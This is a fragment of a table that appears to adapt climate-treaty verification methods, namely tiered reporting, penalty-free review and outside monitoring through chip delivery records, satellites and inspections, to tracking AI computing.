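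| Tiers | Errors in small sources hardly affect the total | The required tier depends on the absolute amount of computing that could be missing, not its share of the total. Reviewers check secret inputs inside secured hardware. |
| Review without penalties | A year's delay does little harm, and most errors are honest | Reviewers receive notice of chip deliveries and can ask questions between reports. A separate body deals with concealment and broken promises. |
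| Outside monitoring | Air carries the evidence across borders | Chip makers open their delivery records. Satellites, whistleblowers and inspections on demand replace the missing common trace. |
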